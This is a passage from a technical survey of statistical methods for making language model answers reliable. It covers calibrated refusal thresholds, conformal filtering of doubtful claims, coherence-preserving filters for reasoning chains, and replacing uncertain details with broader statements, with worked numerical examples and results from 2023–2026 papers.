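LEC takes the same input, a score and a label for each calibration question, and picks the most lenient threshold at which the calibration total is −1 or lower. At a 10% target, a threshold that accepts 8 wrong answers and 82 right ones just qualifies, with an observed error rate of 8.9%. The Clopper–Pearson bound for the same 90 answers, at 90% confidence, is about 14%, so COIN would reject that threshold. *LEC* reports observed error rates below the target across several datasets and extends the method to systems that pass difficult questions to a second model.

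But the total has the same problem as the ratio, because refusing a correct answer raises it and refusing a wrong one lowers it. In *Stability-Compensated Threshold Calibration for Selection-Conditioned Risk Control in Large Language Models*, Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026) show that this breaks the guarantee. They constructed a population of questions for which LEC, with 25 calibration examples and a 20% target, has a true selective risk of about 20.8%. They calculated this figure exactly, so sampling noise can't explain it. The excess is small, and in their tests with twelve combinations of model and dataset, LEC's measured error at a 20% target never exceeded 20.2%. LEC has a decent practical record but no finite-sample proof.

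*Asymptotic Risk Calibration for Selective Question Answering* (Lin and Dong, 2026) rules out thresholds that pass only by chance by requiring the average to be low enough at the chosen threshold and at every stricter candidate, with a small correction of (1 − α)/(n + 1). If the data are exchangeable and some regularity conditions hold, selective risk meets the target in the limit as the calibration set grows, but this is not guaranteed for a set of any particular size. With two models of 7 and 8 billion parameters and a 15% target, the average error was 14.3% on a conversational dataset and 13.8% on a medical one. The system answered 46.2% and 58.7% of the questions, respectively, about 6 and 7 percentage points more than with a Hoeffding bound.

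The stability-compensated method of Wang, Ye and colleagues has a finite-sample guarantee. The guarantee requires independent draws, scores without ties, and separate labelled data to certify a starting point, called the anchor. The anchor is a strict threshold whose selective risk is below the target. Its margin η is the answer rate times the gap between the target and the selective risk. For example, if an anchor shows half of all answers and 4% of those shown are wrong, its margin at a 20% target is 0.5 × (0.20 − 0.04) = 0.08.

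From the anchor, the system may lower the threshold past at most h more calibration scores, and it uses the most lenient setting that keeps the calibration total low enough. A new question falls in this extra range with probability at most h/(n + 1), and if it does, it adds at most 1 − α to the count. The anchor's margin covers this increase as long as (1 − α)h ≤ (n + 1)η. (The full condition also allows for the small chance that the anchor itself looks unsafe in the calibration data.) With 999 calibration examples, h can be as large as about 100 for the anchor above.

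The resulting guarantee is that, with probability at least 1 − δ over the data used to certify the anchor, selective risk is at most α on average over calibration sets and new questions. Because this bound is an average, it does not cover the individual threshold a developer ends up with.

At a 20% error target, the best-performing version of the method raised Qwen2.5-32B's answer rate on common-sense questions from 67.3% at the anchor to 77.5%. About 23% of the extra answers were wrong, which is above the target, but the anchor's low error rate kept the overall error rate at 7.8%. On TriviaQA, the margins were small and the gains nearly vanished. The smaller Qwen2.5 model answered only 0.4% of questions, compared with 34.7% under LEC.

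The same paper compares its new method with Learn then Test, an older, general framework for choosing thresholds by statistical tests. Learn then Test kept more answers in 51 of 60 comparisons, with three ties, and its guarantee covers the individual threshold. A developer who needs to control selective risk would therefore usually do better with Learn then Test. The new method is mainly useful for understanding what LEC's reasoning needs to be valid.

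### The minimum refusal rate

No choice of bound can rescue a target that is too strict for the model. Let μ be the error rate when the system answers everything, and let p be the answer rate once it starts refusing. If selective risk is at most α, wrong answers shown make up at most αp of all questions. Wrong answers withheld make up at most 1 − p, which is the case where every refusal catches an error. Together they must account for all the model's errors, so

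μ ≤ αp + (1 − p),

which rearranges to

1 − p ≥ (μ − α)/(1 − α).

If a model is wrong on 24 of 100 questions and the target is an error rate of at most 10% among the answers it gives, the system must refuse at least 14/0.9, or 15.6, of every 100 questions. Refusing 14 would not be enough, because even if all 14 refused answers were wrong, the remaining 86 would include 10 errors, or 11.6%. A joint target of 10% would need only 14 refusals, because it measures errors as a share of all 100 questions, including those refused.

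A system reaches this floor only if every answer it refuses is wrong. In the example, the 15.6 answers per 100 with the lowest scores must all be errors, while the other 8.4 errors can rank anywhere among the answers shown. With a score unrelated to correctness, selective risk is μ at every threshold, so the system can meet a target below μ only by refusing everything. For answers that are simply right or wrong, Kotte attributes refusals above the floor to ranking errors in the score, apart from the extra refusals needed because the calibration set is finite. Better scores and more calibration data can reduce that excess. Lowering the floor requires a more accurate model, a higher target or a restriction to easier questions.

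Kotte computed the floor for eight datasets at a 10% target. For a 72-billion-parameter model on CoNLL, a task of finding names in news text, μ was 0.24 and the floor was 15.6%. The loss on CoNLL is a graded score for each text, but the same formula applies. On NQ Open, a set of factual questions, five smaller models had an average μ of 0.804, which gives a floor of 78.2%. Even a system that could identify every wrong answer would have to refuse almost four in five of these questions to meet the target.

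### How often a target can be certified

Kotte's 2026 preprint also reports how often a developer could have certified a target. It covers 716 configurations, each combining a model, a dataset, a score and one of four targets between 5% and 20%. Each configuration went through a strict-to-lenient scan once for each of three tests, with δ at 10%.

The Hoeffding test certified 51 configurations (7.1%), a test based on the empirical Bernstein bound certified 72, and a betting test certified 80 (11.2%). The empirical Bernstein bound has a smaller margin when the losses vary little. The betting test starts with a wealth of 1 and bets on each answered calibration example that the risk is below the target, so wealth grows with right answers and shrinks with wrong ones. A threshold passes if wealth reaches 10, which would happen with probability at most 10% if the true risk were at or above the target.

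On test data from the same datasets, no certified configuration missed its target on the main split, and the betting test had one miss in 409 certifications over five random splits. That is far below the 10% that δ permits, which suggests that the tests are quite conservative. Thresholds did much worse in Kotte's transfers to different datasets.

Most of the certificates were for tasks where a guarantee was least necessary. The betting test certified 80 configurations. Of these, 72 were among the 88 configurations whose losses hardly varied, as in a data-extraction task with a 3% error rate, and eight were among the other 628. No configuration passed on NQ Open, even at a 20% target. Combining several scores into one did not certify any configuration that a single score had not.

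More lenient targets helped somewhat. At a 40% target, the best test certified 28% of score configurations for finding names, 19% for multiple-choice questions and 13% for factual questions. Larger models also helped. Average risk fell from 49% with the 3-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 to 36% with the 14-billion version, and the 72-billion version passed on CoNLL at a 25% target. Current commercial models make fewer errors than any of these, so the same tests would probably certify more of them.

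The low count is partly due to where the scans start, not only to the models. Kotte starts each scan at the strictest threshold that leaves at least 20 answered calibration examples. At a 10% target, the Hoeffding test needs at least 150 answered examples to pass, and a similar calculation gives about 50 for the betting test. A configuration whose strictest threshold leaves 30 answers therefore fails immediately, even if a more lenient threshold would have passed. Starting the scans with more answers might have certified more configurations without weakening the guarantee.

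### Returning several answers instead

Some methods respond to uncertainty by returning several candidate answers rather than refusing. If asked for the year of Curie's second Nobel Prize, such a system might return "1911, 1913 or 1921". Conformal Language Modeling, which Quach and colleagues introduced in 2023, calibrates rules for sampling and filtering answers so that, as Lin and Dong describe it, the set contains an acceptable one with high probability. SAFER, a later method, also calibrates how many samples to draw, and abstains if the permitted number isn't enough. The guarantee covers the set and not any single member, so most of the candidates may be wrong. Lee and colleagues note that someone still has to pick one, and that this choice can introduce a selection bias. The approach is therefore more useful to someone who can rule out wrong candidates, such as a doctor considering three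 diagnoses, than to a user who doesn't know enough to choose between them.

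## Removing claims and sentences from a response

Response-level methods would withhold the whole Curie answer because of one wrong date. Conformal factuality, the method of Mohri and Hashimoto, removes only the claims that look doubtful.

### From calibration answers to a filtered answer

The method has six steps:

1. A language model splits each calibration answer into claims.
2. A scoring method gives each claim a reliability score.
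3. The developer labels every claim true or false and finds the answer's safe threshold, the lowest threshold above which every claim is true.
4. The developer takes the conformal quantile of these safe thresholds.
5. The system splits and scores a new answer in the same way, and removes every claim that does not score above the quantile.
6. A language model merges the remaining claims into prose.

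Suppose a calibration answer has four claims, with scores of 0.9 (true), 0.7 (true), 0.6 (false) and 0.4 (true). A threshold of 0.5 keeps the top three claims, including the false one. A threshold just above 0.6 keeps only the top two, both true. The developer records 0.6 as the lowest safe threshold for this answer, because the system will later keep only claims that score strictly above its cut-off. The claim at 0.4 is true, but any threshold low enough to keep it also keeps the false claim, which scores higher.

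The developer needs only one number per answer, the score of its highest-scoring false claim, because the filtered answer is fully correct exactly when that claim is removed. *Multi-LLM Adaptive Conformal Inference for Reliable LLM Responses* describes this as compressing a requirement on the whole document into a single quantity, which the quantile calculation needs. If an answer has no false claims, the developer records the lowest possible value, which is 0 here.

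Suppose nine calibration answers have recorded values of 0, 0.15, 0.22, 0.35, 0.41, 0.52, 0.6, 0.68 and 0.83. For a 20% target, the threshold is the 8th smallest value, 0.68. The table shows what happens to the Curie answer at this threshold, using invented scores.

| Claim | Score | 20% target (threshold 0.68) | 10% target (threshold 0.83) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Curie was born in Warsaw | 0.95 | Keep | Keep |
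| Curie was born in 1867 | 0.91 | Keep | Keep |
| Curie shared the 1903 Nobel Prize in Physics | 0.88 | Keep | Keep |
| Curie won a Nobel Prize in Chemistry | 0.75 | Keep | Delete |
| Curie's Chemistry prize came in 1921 | 0.66 | Delete | Delete |

The 20% target happens to remove only the error, while the 10% target also removes a true claim. A 5% target would need the 10th smallest of nine values, which does not exist, so the system would have to delete everything.

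### Correctness as coverage

Ordinary conformal prediction guarantees that a set of candidates contains the right answer, whereas conformal factuality returns a single text. Mohri and Hashimoto connect the two through entailment. For any output y, let E(y) be the set of all statements that entail y, so that if any one of them is true, y must be true. Let y* be a true reference text, such as a correct answer or an encyclopedia page. The output is correct exactly when y* entails it, which means that y* belongs to E(y). E(y) therefore serves as the prediction set.

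A vaguer output has a larger set because more statements entail it. "Curie won a second Nobel Prize in 1921" and "Curie won a second Nobel Prize in 1911" both entail "Curie won a second Nobel Prize", but only the second entails that she won it in 1911. Deleting a claim therefore enlarges the set, just as adding a candidate enlarges an ordinary prediction set. The system never has to list the set's members, which would be impossible.

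The theorem assumes that the n calibration examples and the new one are exchangeable, and that α is at least 1/(n + 1). Then

P(every claim kept in the new answer is true) ≥ 1 − α.

If no two recorded values are equal, the probability is also at most 1 − α + 1/(n + 1), so the filter isn't much stricter than it needs to be.

The proof uses the same counting argument as the conformal quantile. Let r be the value that the developer would record for the new answer if its labels were available. The threshold is the kth smallest recorded value, where k is (n + 1)(1 − α) rounded up, so r is at or below the threshold with probability k/(n + 1). This probability is at least 1 − α and exceeds it by less than 1/(n + 1). When r is at or below the threshold, the highest-scoring false claim does not pass, so everything the system keeps is true. In the example with nine answers and a 20% target, k is 8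 and the probability is exactly 80%.

Whether a claim counts as "true" here depends on how the claims were labeled. Mohri and Hashimoto sorted claims into factual, subjective, unverifiable and false, and counted the subjective ones as correct. Other developers accept only claims that a reference supports, so the same 90% guarantee may mean different things in two systems.

### When no claim survives

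Every statement entails an output that makes no claims, so an empty answer counts as correct. Refusing the whole response is therefore the extreme case of removing claims. In one example from Mohri and Hashimoto, GPT-4 wrote five sentences about Luis Guillermo Rivera, whom it described as a Colombian high jumper. The filtered output contains only a statement of uncertainty and a recommendation to use a search engine.

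A high rate of correct answers may mean only that few claims are left. Chen and colleagues therefore report the share of outputs that keep at least one claim. Rehman and Yeh (2026), in *Conformal Factuality Control for Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, show how low that share can be. They studied systems that search for documents up to three times per question, basing each new search on earlier results. They tested Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-4o-mini on 60 questions from each of three datasets.

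Without filtering, 56% to 76% of the responses were fully supported, depending on the model and dataset. With filtering at a 95% target, 96% to 97% were. But the filter kept only 4% to 31% of the claims, and only 10% to 51% of the responses had any claims left.

These numbers also give a minimum error rate for the non-empty responses, the only ones users would read. In every combination of model and dataset, at least 2.8% of all responses still contained an unsupported claim. In the combination with the most deletions, only 9.7% of responses were non-empty, so at least 29% of those contained an unsupported claim. This estimate is rough because each test half had just 30 questions and about three non-empty responses. The same model also wrote the answers and labelled the claims. Still, the 95% target did not mean that 95% of the non-empty responses were free of unsupported claims.

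The small calibration set contributed to the losses. With 30 calibration answers, a 95% target requires the threshold to be the largest recorded value, so a single unsupported claim with a high score was enough to set it for every question.

### The first experiment and later costs

Mohri and Hashimoto tested the method on GPT-4, which is now several generations old. They took the first 50 inputs from each of three datasets: requests for biographies, real search queries, and competition mathematics problems. They labelled the claims by hand because they had found extensive errors in earlier labels from crowd workers. They split each dataset in half 1,000 times, each time using 25 answers to set the threshold and 25 to test it.

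The average share of fully correct answers closely followed the target. When claims were scored by agreement with five alternative answers, filtering raised the share of fully correct biographies from about 25% to about 80% and kept around half of the claims. Most biographies lost about half their claims, so the system was not just refusing some questions and leaving other answers unchanged. For the search queries, removing about a quarter of the claims raised the share by about 15 percentage points from around 75%. A similar gain on the mathematics problems removed only about a tenth of the claims.

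The results had a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points across splits. About half of that variance would be expected from the test data alone, because each test half held only 25 answers. The rest, equivalent to a standard deviation of about 6 points, comes from which answers were drawn for the calibration set.

Later experiments with smaller models deleted much more. *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Improving Factuality of Generations by Large Language Models* applied the original method to long answers from Mistral 7B and Gemma 3 12B on eight topics, from biographies to landmarks. With an 80% target, the method removed between 79% and 90% of claims, depending on the model and topic, and left an average of about four per answer. It removed 82% of Mistral's true claims and 81% of Gemma's.

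The scores and models differ from those in the GPT-4 experiment, but answer length probably matters too. The published averages imply roughly 25 claims per answer. The safe threshold for an answer depends on its highest-scoring false claim, and longer answers usually contain more false claims. If false claims had random scores between 0 and 1, the highest would average 0.5 for an answer with one false claim, 0.8 with four and 0.9 with nine. Long answers can therefore need a stricter threshold even if the model gets the same proportion of claims wrong.

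### Every claim correct, or few false claims on average

A reader of a 25-claim answer may accept one error. Two weaker guarantees allow for this. One requires that, with a stated probability, at least a certain fraction of the claims the system keeps be true. The other limits the average share of false claims among them. The table applies all three standards to the answer whose claims have scores of 0.9 (true), 0.7 (true), 0.6 (false) and 0.4 (true).

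| Claims kept | Are all of them true? | Are at least 70% true? | Share that is false |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four | No | Yes | 1/4 |
| Top three | No | No | 1/3 |
| Top two | Yes | Yes | 0 |
| None | Yes, by convention | Yes, by convention | 0, by convention |

A guarantee that all claims are true in 90% of answers also limits the average share of false claims per answer to 10%, because the share in any one answer can't exceed 100%. The reverse does not hold. If every answer keeps ten claims and one of them is false, the average share is 10%, but no answer is fully correct.

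Mohri and Hashimoto tested the version that requires a fraction of the claims to be true (70% for biographies, 90% for search queries and 80% for mathematics) and found only small gains. The table shows a possible reason, which is that keeping all four claims meets the 70% standard but the slightly stricter threshold that keeps three does not. Their method accepts a threshold only if every stricter one is also safe, so the developer still has to record 0.6, as under the full standard. Short answers gain little in any case, because at 80% an answer can contain a false claim only if it keeps at least five claims.

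*IntroConformal* (Atabuzzaman, Alexander and Thomas, 2026) limits the average share of false claims for models that describe images. It scores each claim by asking the same model whether the claim is true of the image and comparing the probabilities the model gives to "Yes" and "No". For LLaVA-1.5, an open model with 7 billion parameters, this score had an AUROC of 0.82 on everyday scenes, compared with 0.63 for an older score from a separate image-matching model. Filtering with the new score removed every claim from 25% of responses, compared with 57% with the older score.

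The false share can rise as the threshold tightens, from 1/4 to 1/3 in the table, so ordinary conformal risk control does not apply. Atabuzzaman and colleagues instead add a Hoeffding margin to the average false share at each threshold, and accept a threshold if the total is at most 10%. They had 400 calibration images and allowed for up to 20,000 candidate thresholds. Choosing the best of so many weakens the result, and they can guarantee, with 90% confidence, only that the average false share is at most 17%. By the same formula, they could never guarantee 10% with 400 images and 20,000 thresholds, because the margin alone is about 12 percentage points. Testing a fixed list of thresholds from strict to lenient, as for whole responses, would avoid the correction for choosing among many thresholds.

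On 100 test images of everyday scenes, an average of 5.4% of the claims left in each LLaVA-1.5 response were false, and 91% of responses had no false claims left. These figures imply that, on average, about 60% of the surviving claims in the other nine responses were false, so a few answers can be very bad even when the average is low.

Empty responses can make the average even more misleading, because they count as having a false share of zero. Atabuzzaman and colleagues tested LLaVA-1.5's descriptions of 100 invoice images, scoring claims by token probability. This score ranked claims no better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.49. The average false share was 7.0%, well within the 17% limit, but 92 of the responses were empty, so the false share in the other eight must have averaged nearly 88%.

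Random labelling errors made this system more cautious and less useful. When Atabuzzaman and colleagues flipped 15% of the calibration labels at random, the share of empty responses to everyday scenes rose from 25% to 77%, and the share of false claims fell below 0.1%. Labels that consistently marked false claims as true could instead make the threshold too lenient.

*Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) offers a less conservative way to limit the average false share. Angelopoulos and colleagues' repair takes each answer's worst loss before averaging. Prinster and colleagues average first and require that average to meet the target at every threshold from the chosen one upwards. Suppose one answer has a false share of 0.5 at the first of two thresholds and 0 at the second, and another has the opposite. The average is 0.25 at both thresholds, but averaging each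 answer's worst case gives 0.5.

The test used medical answers from GPT-3.5-Turbo that other researchers had already split into claims and labelled. The measured false share stayed at or below the target, and the method kept at least as many true claims as the older repair or Learn then Test. Its guarantee allows a small excess over the target, which depends on how much the threshold changes when one calibration example changes. The guarantee also assumes that the loss changes smoothly with the threshold, which doesn't fit well here because the false share jumps whenever a claim is removed. For this reason, the experiment supports the method more strongly than the theorem does.

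### Sentences or claims as the unit

All of these experiments filter claims. A system could run the same procedure on whole sentences by giving each sentence one score and one label. This would take less computation, because the system would have fewer items to check and wouldn't need a model to split or merge the text. The remaining sentences would also keep their original wording.

The drawback of deleting whole sentences is that one false claim makes a sentence false. If a sentence contains three claims, each independently 95% likely to be true, all three are true about 86% of the time (0.95³). When the sentence is false, usually only one claim is wrong, so deleting the sentence also discards two true claims. In practice, errors often occur together. A model that has confused two people may get a birthplace, a date and an occupation wrong in the same sentence, and deleting that sentence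 then discards much less true information.

The average share of false content depends on whether the developer counts claims or sentences, although "everything left is true" means the same thing either way. Suppose an answer has ten sentences with three claims each, and one claim is false. The false share is 1 in 30, or 3.3%, if the developer counts claims, and 1 in 10 if the developer counts sentences, so the answer would meet a 5% target only when counted by claims. Even two systems that both count claims may not be comparable, since there is no agreed way to split a text into claims. Mohri and Hashimoto make this point about their own partial guarantee, which they state only for a given list of claims.

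Sentences are the most suitable unit to remove when each one makes a single point, as in a list of facts. Claims are a better unit for dense prose, provided the system can separate them and put them back together without changing their meaning.

### Errors from splitting

A splitter can make its pieces too large. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) reports a recurring error in which the splitter left a statement with several parts whole, and the checker accepted it on evidence for only some of those parts. For example, if "Curie won a Nobel Prize in Chemistry in 1921" remains a single claim, the checker may accept it despite the wrong date because a page confirms the Chemistry prize.

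Pieces can also be too small to make sense alone. *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (2025) discusses a claim about a man's position on government regulation. Without the context, a fact-checker might find that he took a different position on regulation of AI or healthcare and mark the claim false, although nothing contradicts the original sentence. This mistake can delete a true claim during filtering, and during calibration it can raise the threshold for every later answer.

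Some text should not become a claim. *DecMetrics* (2025) warns that splitters may extract examples and hypotheticals, which no one can verify. Opinions are harder to handle because they are often mixed with facts. The splitting prompt in *TriQua* (2026) has a rule for sentences such as "The innovative Company X released Product Y", in which the release is a fact and "innovative" is a judgement. If the text reports someone else's opinion, the prompt treats the existence of that opinion as the fact. "Critics described the movie as thrilling" therefore becomes a claim about what critics said, which a checker can verify without judging the movie.

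A splitter may also miss details. In an example from Atabuzzaman and colleagues, LLaVA-1.5 describes a table with a pizza, a wine glass, cups, a fork, a knife, two bowls and a bottle. The splitter's six claims omit the fork, knife, bowls and bottle. If the system builds its output from the surviving claims, these details disappear, whether true or not. If it instead cuts rejected claims from the original text, they reach the user unchecked.

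Splitting errors do not automatically break the guarantee. Calibration answers go through the same splitter as new ones, so the threshold reflects the splitter's usual mistakes. But the guarantee covers only the claims the splitter lists, as the labellers interpreted them.

### Errors from merging

The labels apply to individual claims, but the user reads a text that a model has merged from the claims left after filtering. To extend the theorem to this text, Mohri and Hashimoto assume that it is correct exactly when every claim in it is correct. The merging model must therefore not add claims, drop them or change their meaning. Mohri and Hashimoto used GPT-4 for merging and instructed it to use only the facts provided. They labelled the claims before filtering, so their measured rates of correct answers do not count any errors that GPT-4 made while merging.

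One of their examples shows that an edited response can still hint at a removed claim. GPT-4's original biography of the para-athlete Sharad Kumar said that he had polio as a child and took up sport despite this. The filter removed the polio claim, but the merged text still says that he pursued sport "despite his condition", without naming the condition. The phrase may have come from the splitter, which has to replace words like "this" with what they refer to, or from the merger.

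Even an accurate merger can leave a misleading answer. Asked about John Estes, GPT-4 listed four people with that name and said it could not tell which one the user meant. The filtered text describes only the blues musician Sleepy John Estes. The remaining claims may all be true, but the user no longer learns that the name is ambiguous. The guarantee covers only the truth of the remaining claims, so it doesn't protect against misleading omissions.

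Mohri and Hashimoto suggest showing the list of claims next to the merged text so users can compare them. A system could also show the list alone, which would avoid merging errors but make the answer less pleasant to read. Neither option helps when one claim depends on another. *Though Language Models Err While They Strive* (2026) points out that treating claims separately works for biographies but fails for reasoning, where each step depends on earlier ones.

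## Keeping reasoning intact and rewording instead of deleting

Deleting claims can damage an answer even when every claim left in it is true. In a chain of reasoning, the filter may delete a premise and keep the conclusion that needs it. Deletion also discards claims that would be true if stated less exactly. If a model says Marie Curie was born on 9 November 1867, the day is wrong (she was born on the 7th), but "born in 1867" is correct. The methods that fix these problems differ in whether their guarantee covers the text the user reads or only the claims that go into it.

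### Keeping a step only with its premises

Suppose a rectangle is 6 cm long and has a perimeter of 20 cm. A user asks for its area and for the side length of a square with the same perimeter. The model answers in four correct steps, but the second has a low score. The table uses invented scores and a threshold of 0.6.

| Step | Rests on | Score | Claim deletion | Coherent filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
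| 1. Length and width add up to 10 cm | The question | 0.9 | Keep | Keep |
| 2. The width is 4 cm | Step 1 | 0.5 | Delete | Delete |
| 3. The area is 24 cm² | Steps 1 and 2 | 0.8 | Keep | Delete |
| 4. The square's sides are 5 cm | The question | 0.7 | Keep | Keep |

Deleting individual claims can leave an answer that states an area of 24 cm² but not the width the model used to calculate it. In *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality*, Rubin-Toles, Gambhir and colleagues (2025) propose a stricter standard that rules this out. An ordered list of claims is coherently factual if each claim can be deduced from the claims before it, the question and an agreed body of background knowledge. They leave "deducible" undefined because it depends on the reader. A step that is obvious to a mathematician may need several lines of explanation for a schoolchild.

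Their filter works as follows:

1. A language model reads the claims and draws a graph, with an arrow from each claim to every claim that rests on it.
2. For each possible threshold, the system keeps the claims that score above it, then removes any claim that has lost a premise, directly or further back in the chain.
3. For each calibration answer, the developer records the lowest threshold above which every set of remaining claims is coherently factual.
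4. The developer takes the conformal quantile of the recorded values, as in ordinary claim deletion.

In the table, this rule removes a true statement about the area, but it can make the threshold more lenient. Suppose a calibration answer has the same scores, but step 2 gives the width as 3 cm and step 3 gives the area as 18 cm². Under claim deletion, the developer records 0.8, the score of the false area. Under the coherent filter, the false area can't appear until step 2 does, so the developer records only 0.5. Such chains of errors are common. Half of the graphs with any wrong claims had an arrow from one wrong claim to another.

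### The altered guarantee and the results on mathematics

If the calibration and new examples are exchangeable, the steps that the filter keeps are coherently factual with probability at least 1 − α. Poor graphs make the filter remove more true steps, but the guarantee still holds provided the developer labels the filtered sets of steps directly.

Labelling every filtered set is slow, so Rubin-Toles and colleagues also tried a shortcut. An annotator labels each step once, assuming its premises are true, and relies on the graph for everything else, so the quality of the graph now matters. On competition mathematics, thresholds from these labels met their targets when checked against direct labels. On FELM, a set of word problems, the results differed somewhat from the targets. Wrong graphs may be the cause, but the researchers had no direct labels for FELM to check this.

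For the mathematics test, Rubin-Toles and colleagues reused GPT-4 answers from Mohri and Hashimoto's experiment and used GPT-4o to generate the graphs. The filter kept close to 80% of the claims at 90% coherent factuality, and nearly 90% of them at 85%. Ordinary claim deletion missed its targets when measured by coherent factuality.

A simpler method runs ordinary deletion first and then removes the claims that have lost a premise. This also gives coherent answers, but it is usually stricter than the target requires, so it keeps fewer claims at the same target. Treating each solution as a chain in which each step depends on the one before also kept fewer claims at most targets.

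The graph can also improve the scores. One version averages a step's own score with the median score of the steps that depend on it. In the rectangle solution, the score of step 2 would rise from 0.5 to 0.65, because the area that follows from it scores 0.8. The developer has to recalibrate after changing the scores this way. With these scores, the filter kept at least 40% of claims even at the strictest targets.

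A coherent answer may still be incomplete. At a 10% target, 64% of the error-free outputs contained a correct final answer, the same share as with ordinary deletion. The rest were sound but partial solutions.

Rubin-Toles and colleagues therefore gave the filtered steps back to the model and asked it to fill in the gaps. The original answers had an error rate of 28%. With a target error rate of 5%, the completed answers had an error rate of 10% when the model started from coherent steps and 26% when it started from the output of ordinary deletion. Even the 10% rate is twice the target, because the guarantee covers only the filtered steps and not the text the model adds afterwards.

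The method suits little besides reasoning. When Rubin-Toles and colleagues tried it on biographies, the graphs were nonsensical and contained loops, because the facts of a person's life rarely follow from one another. GPT-4o also did poorly at drawing graphs for long solutions, where this kind of filter would be most useful.

### Training the score through the filter

The coherent filter is sensitive to bad scores because one low score can remove a whole chain. Hittesdorf, Salzetta and Cheng (2026), in *Differentiable Conformal Training for LLM Reasoning Factuality*, describe a 12-step solution in which every step was correct. The solution used Vieta's formulas, which relate the roots of a polynomial to its coefficients. The model rarely took this route in its other samples, so key steps had an agreement score of zero. At a 6% target, the filter deleted all 12 steps. With a score that Hittesdorf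 and colleagues trained for the purpose, it kept nine.

The score for each claim is a weighted sum of up to 30 features, including agreement between samples, consistency with the claim's premises (as judged by GPT-5 mini) and the claim's position in the graph. The weights are hard to find because the filter makes yes-or-no decisions. A small change in a weight usually changes none of these decisions, so a training algorithm that works by small adjustments has no information about which direction is better.

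Hittesdorf and colleagues therefore train with a softened copy of the filter. If a step's score is s and the threshold is t, the softened filter keeps the step to the degree

1 / (1 + e^(−(s − t)/T)),

where T, the temperature, sets how gradual the change is. The final degree for a step is a weighted geometric mean of its own degree and those of its premises. In the rectangle example, with T = 0.1 and equal weights, the first three steps have degrees of 0.95, 0.27 and 0.88. Step 3 therefore ends up at (0.95 × 0.27 × 0.88)^(1/3), or about 0.61. At T = 0.01, the result is about 0.04, close to the zero that the real filter would give. A small rise in step 2's score now raises the figure for step 3 as well, and the training algorithm can use this.

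During training, the algorithm repeatedly splits the data in two. It computes a softened threshold on one part and adjusts the weights to keep more true claims in the other. After training, the system uses the learned score in the original, unsoftened filter. The guarantee for the filtered steps is therefore the same as before, as long as training does not use the calibration examples.

The paper's headline figure, 141% more claims kept, comes from 202 mathematics problems that GPT-5 mini solved in an average of 7.3 claims each, with a 3% error target. The learned score kept 1.76 claims per problem and the older one 0.73, so the share of claims kept rose from about 10% to 24%. At this target, the share of correct outputs fell just short of the promised 97%. The method met its targets from 5% to 8%, where it kept 60% to 105% more claims than the older score. On 710 FELM problems, which have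 shorter solutions, it met nine of ten targets and kept more claims than the older score at six of those nine.

These gains are real, but the evidence is limited because each test split of the mathematics data held about 30 problems, of which only five or six contained an error. It is also unclear what the learned score measures. For one step it rescued in the Vieta example, 60% of the total came from two features, the step's connections in the graph and its place in the chain. Neither depends on whether the algebra is right. Hittesdorf and colleagues acknowledge that the score may not carry over to reasoning that is well structured but wrong.

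### Correcting a step while the model writes

*Though Language Models Err While They Strive* describes a system that tries to replace wrong steps with right ones during generation, which a filter can't do. It checks each new step against fixed rules such as conservation of energy, against a neural model's judgement, and against any equations or diagrams. The step's risk is the highest of the three weighted results. If the risk is too high, the system discards the step and asks the model for another, with the accepted steps as context. When the chain is complete, a coherent filter selects the steps to show.

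The stated guarantee covers the steps selected from the finished chain, including replacement steps. It holds only if the calibration answers go through the same checks and retries as new ones. A developer would lose the guarantee by adding retries after calibration or by letting a model polish the final text.

On PhyX, a set of physics problems with diagrams, the reported accuracy was 50.1%, compared with 45.8% for GPT-4, and 91.7% of the output was scientifically valid, compared with 76.8%. Each problem took an average of 2.16 attempts, about 16 checks and 53 seconds.

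Regenerating a doubtful step is a sensible idea, but these results are weak evidence that it works and need independent confirmation. The system ran on Doubao, a ByteDance model, so the comparison with GPT-4 doesn't isolate the effect of self-correction. The paper gives two different accuracies for GPT-4 on the same benchmark and two for its own system on mathematics. Parts of it, including a report of failed graphs for biographies, repeat Rubin-Toles and colleagues almost word for word.

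### Replacing a detail with a broader statement

To avoid losing claims that are nearly right, *When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?* (Goren, Galil and El-Yaniv, 2026) proposes selective abstraction, which replaces a doubtful claim with the most specific version that the model is confident about.

The model first splits its answer into claims and states its confidence in each, from 0 to 100. For every claim below the threshold, it writes a series of broader and broader versions, ending with nothing at all, and scores each one. The system selects the most specific version that scores above the threshold, and the model combines the selected versions into a new text. For Curie's birthday, with invented scores, the series might look like this:

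| Version | Confidence | True? |
|---|---|---|
| Curie was born on 9 November 1867 | 55 | No |
| Curie was born in November 1867 | 74 | Yes |
| Curie was born in 1867 | 93 | Yes |

With a threshold of 80, the system writes "born in 1867". This loses the correct month, but deletion would have lost the year too.

To compare this with deletion, Goren and colleagues needed to measure how much an answer still tells the reader. They treat a claim as informative if few things fit its description:

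information = 1 − log(number that fit) / log(number of that kind).

Wikidata, a public database of facts, lists 12,352,844 people, of whom 20,313 were born in London and 135,340 in England. "Born in London" therefore carries about 0.39 units of information and "born in England" about 0.28. Replacing the first with the second keeps about 70% of the claim's information, while deleting the claim keeps none. For a whole answer, retained information is the total after editing divided by the total before. Database counts are a rough guide; in a sample of 100, half of the values based on them were within 0.05 of those based on a person's estimates.

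Risk is the share of claims in the text that an automatic checker can't support from Wikipedia. Every claim counts equally, however little information it contains, which slightly favours rewording over deleting. Suppose an answer has ten claims, two of them false, and the system catches one of the false ones. Deleting it leaves one false claim in nine, or 11.1%, while replacing it with a true but nearly empty statement leaves one in ten, or 10%.

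Goren and colleagues tested GPT-5.2 and four open models on 183 requests for biographies and 76 questions about other subjects. They plotted risk against retained information across all thresholds and measured the area under each curve, where smaller is better. Compared with deleting low-confidence claims, selective abstraction reduced the area by an average of 21% on the biographies and 13% on the other questions. The largest reduction was 36%, for GPT-5.2's biographies.

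The study also tested a simpler method in which the model revises each doubtful claim freely, without writing a series of versions. Selective abstraction beat this method by only 7% and 8%, so most of the benefit seems to come from rewording itself. None of the seven alternatives tested refuses whole answers, so the study doesn't measure the advantage over refusal.

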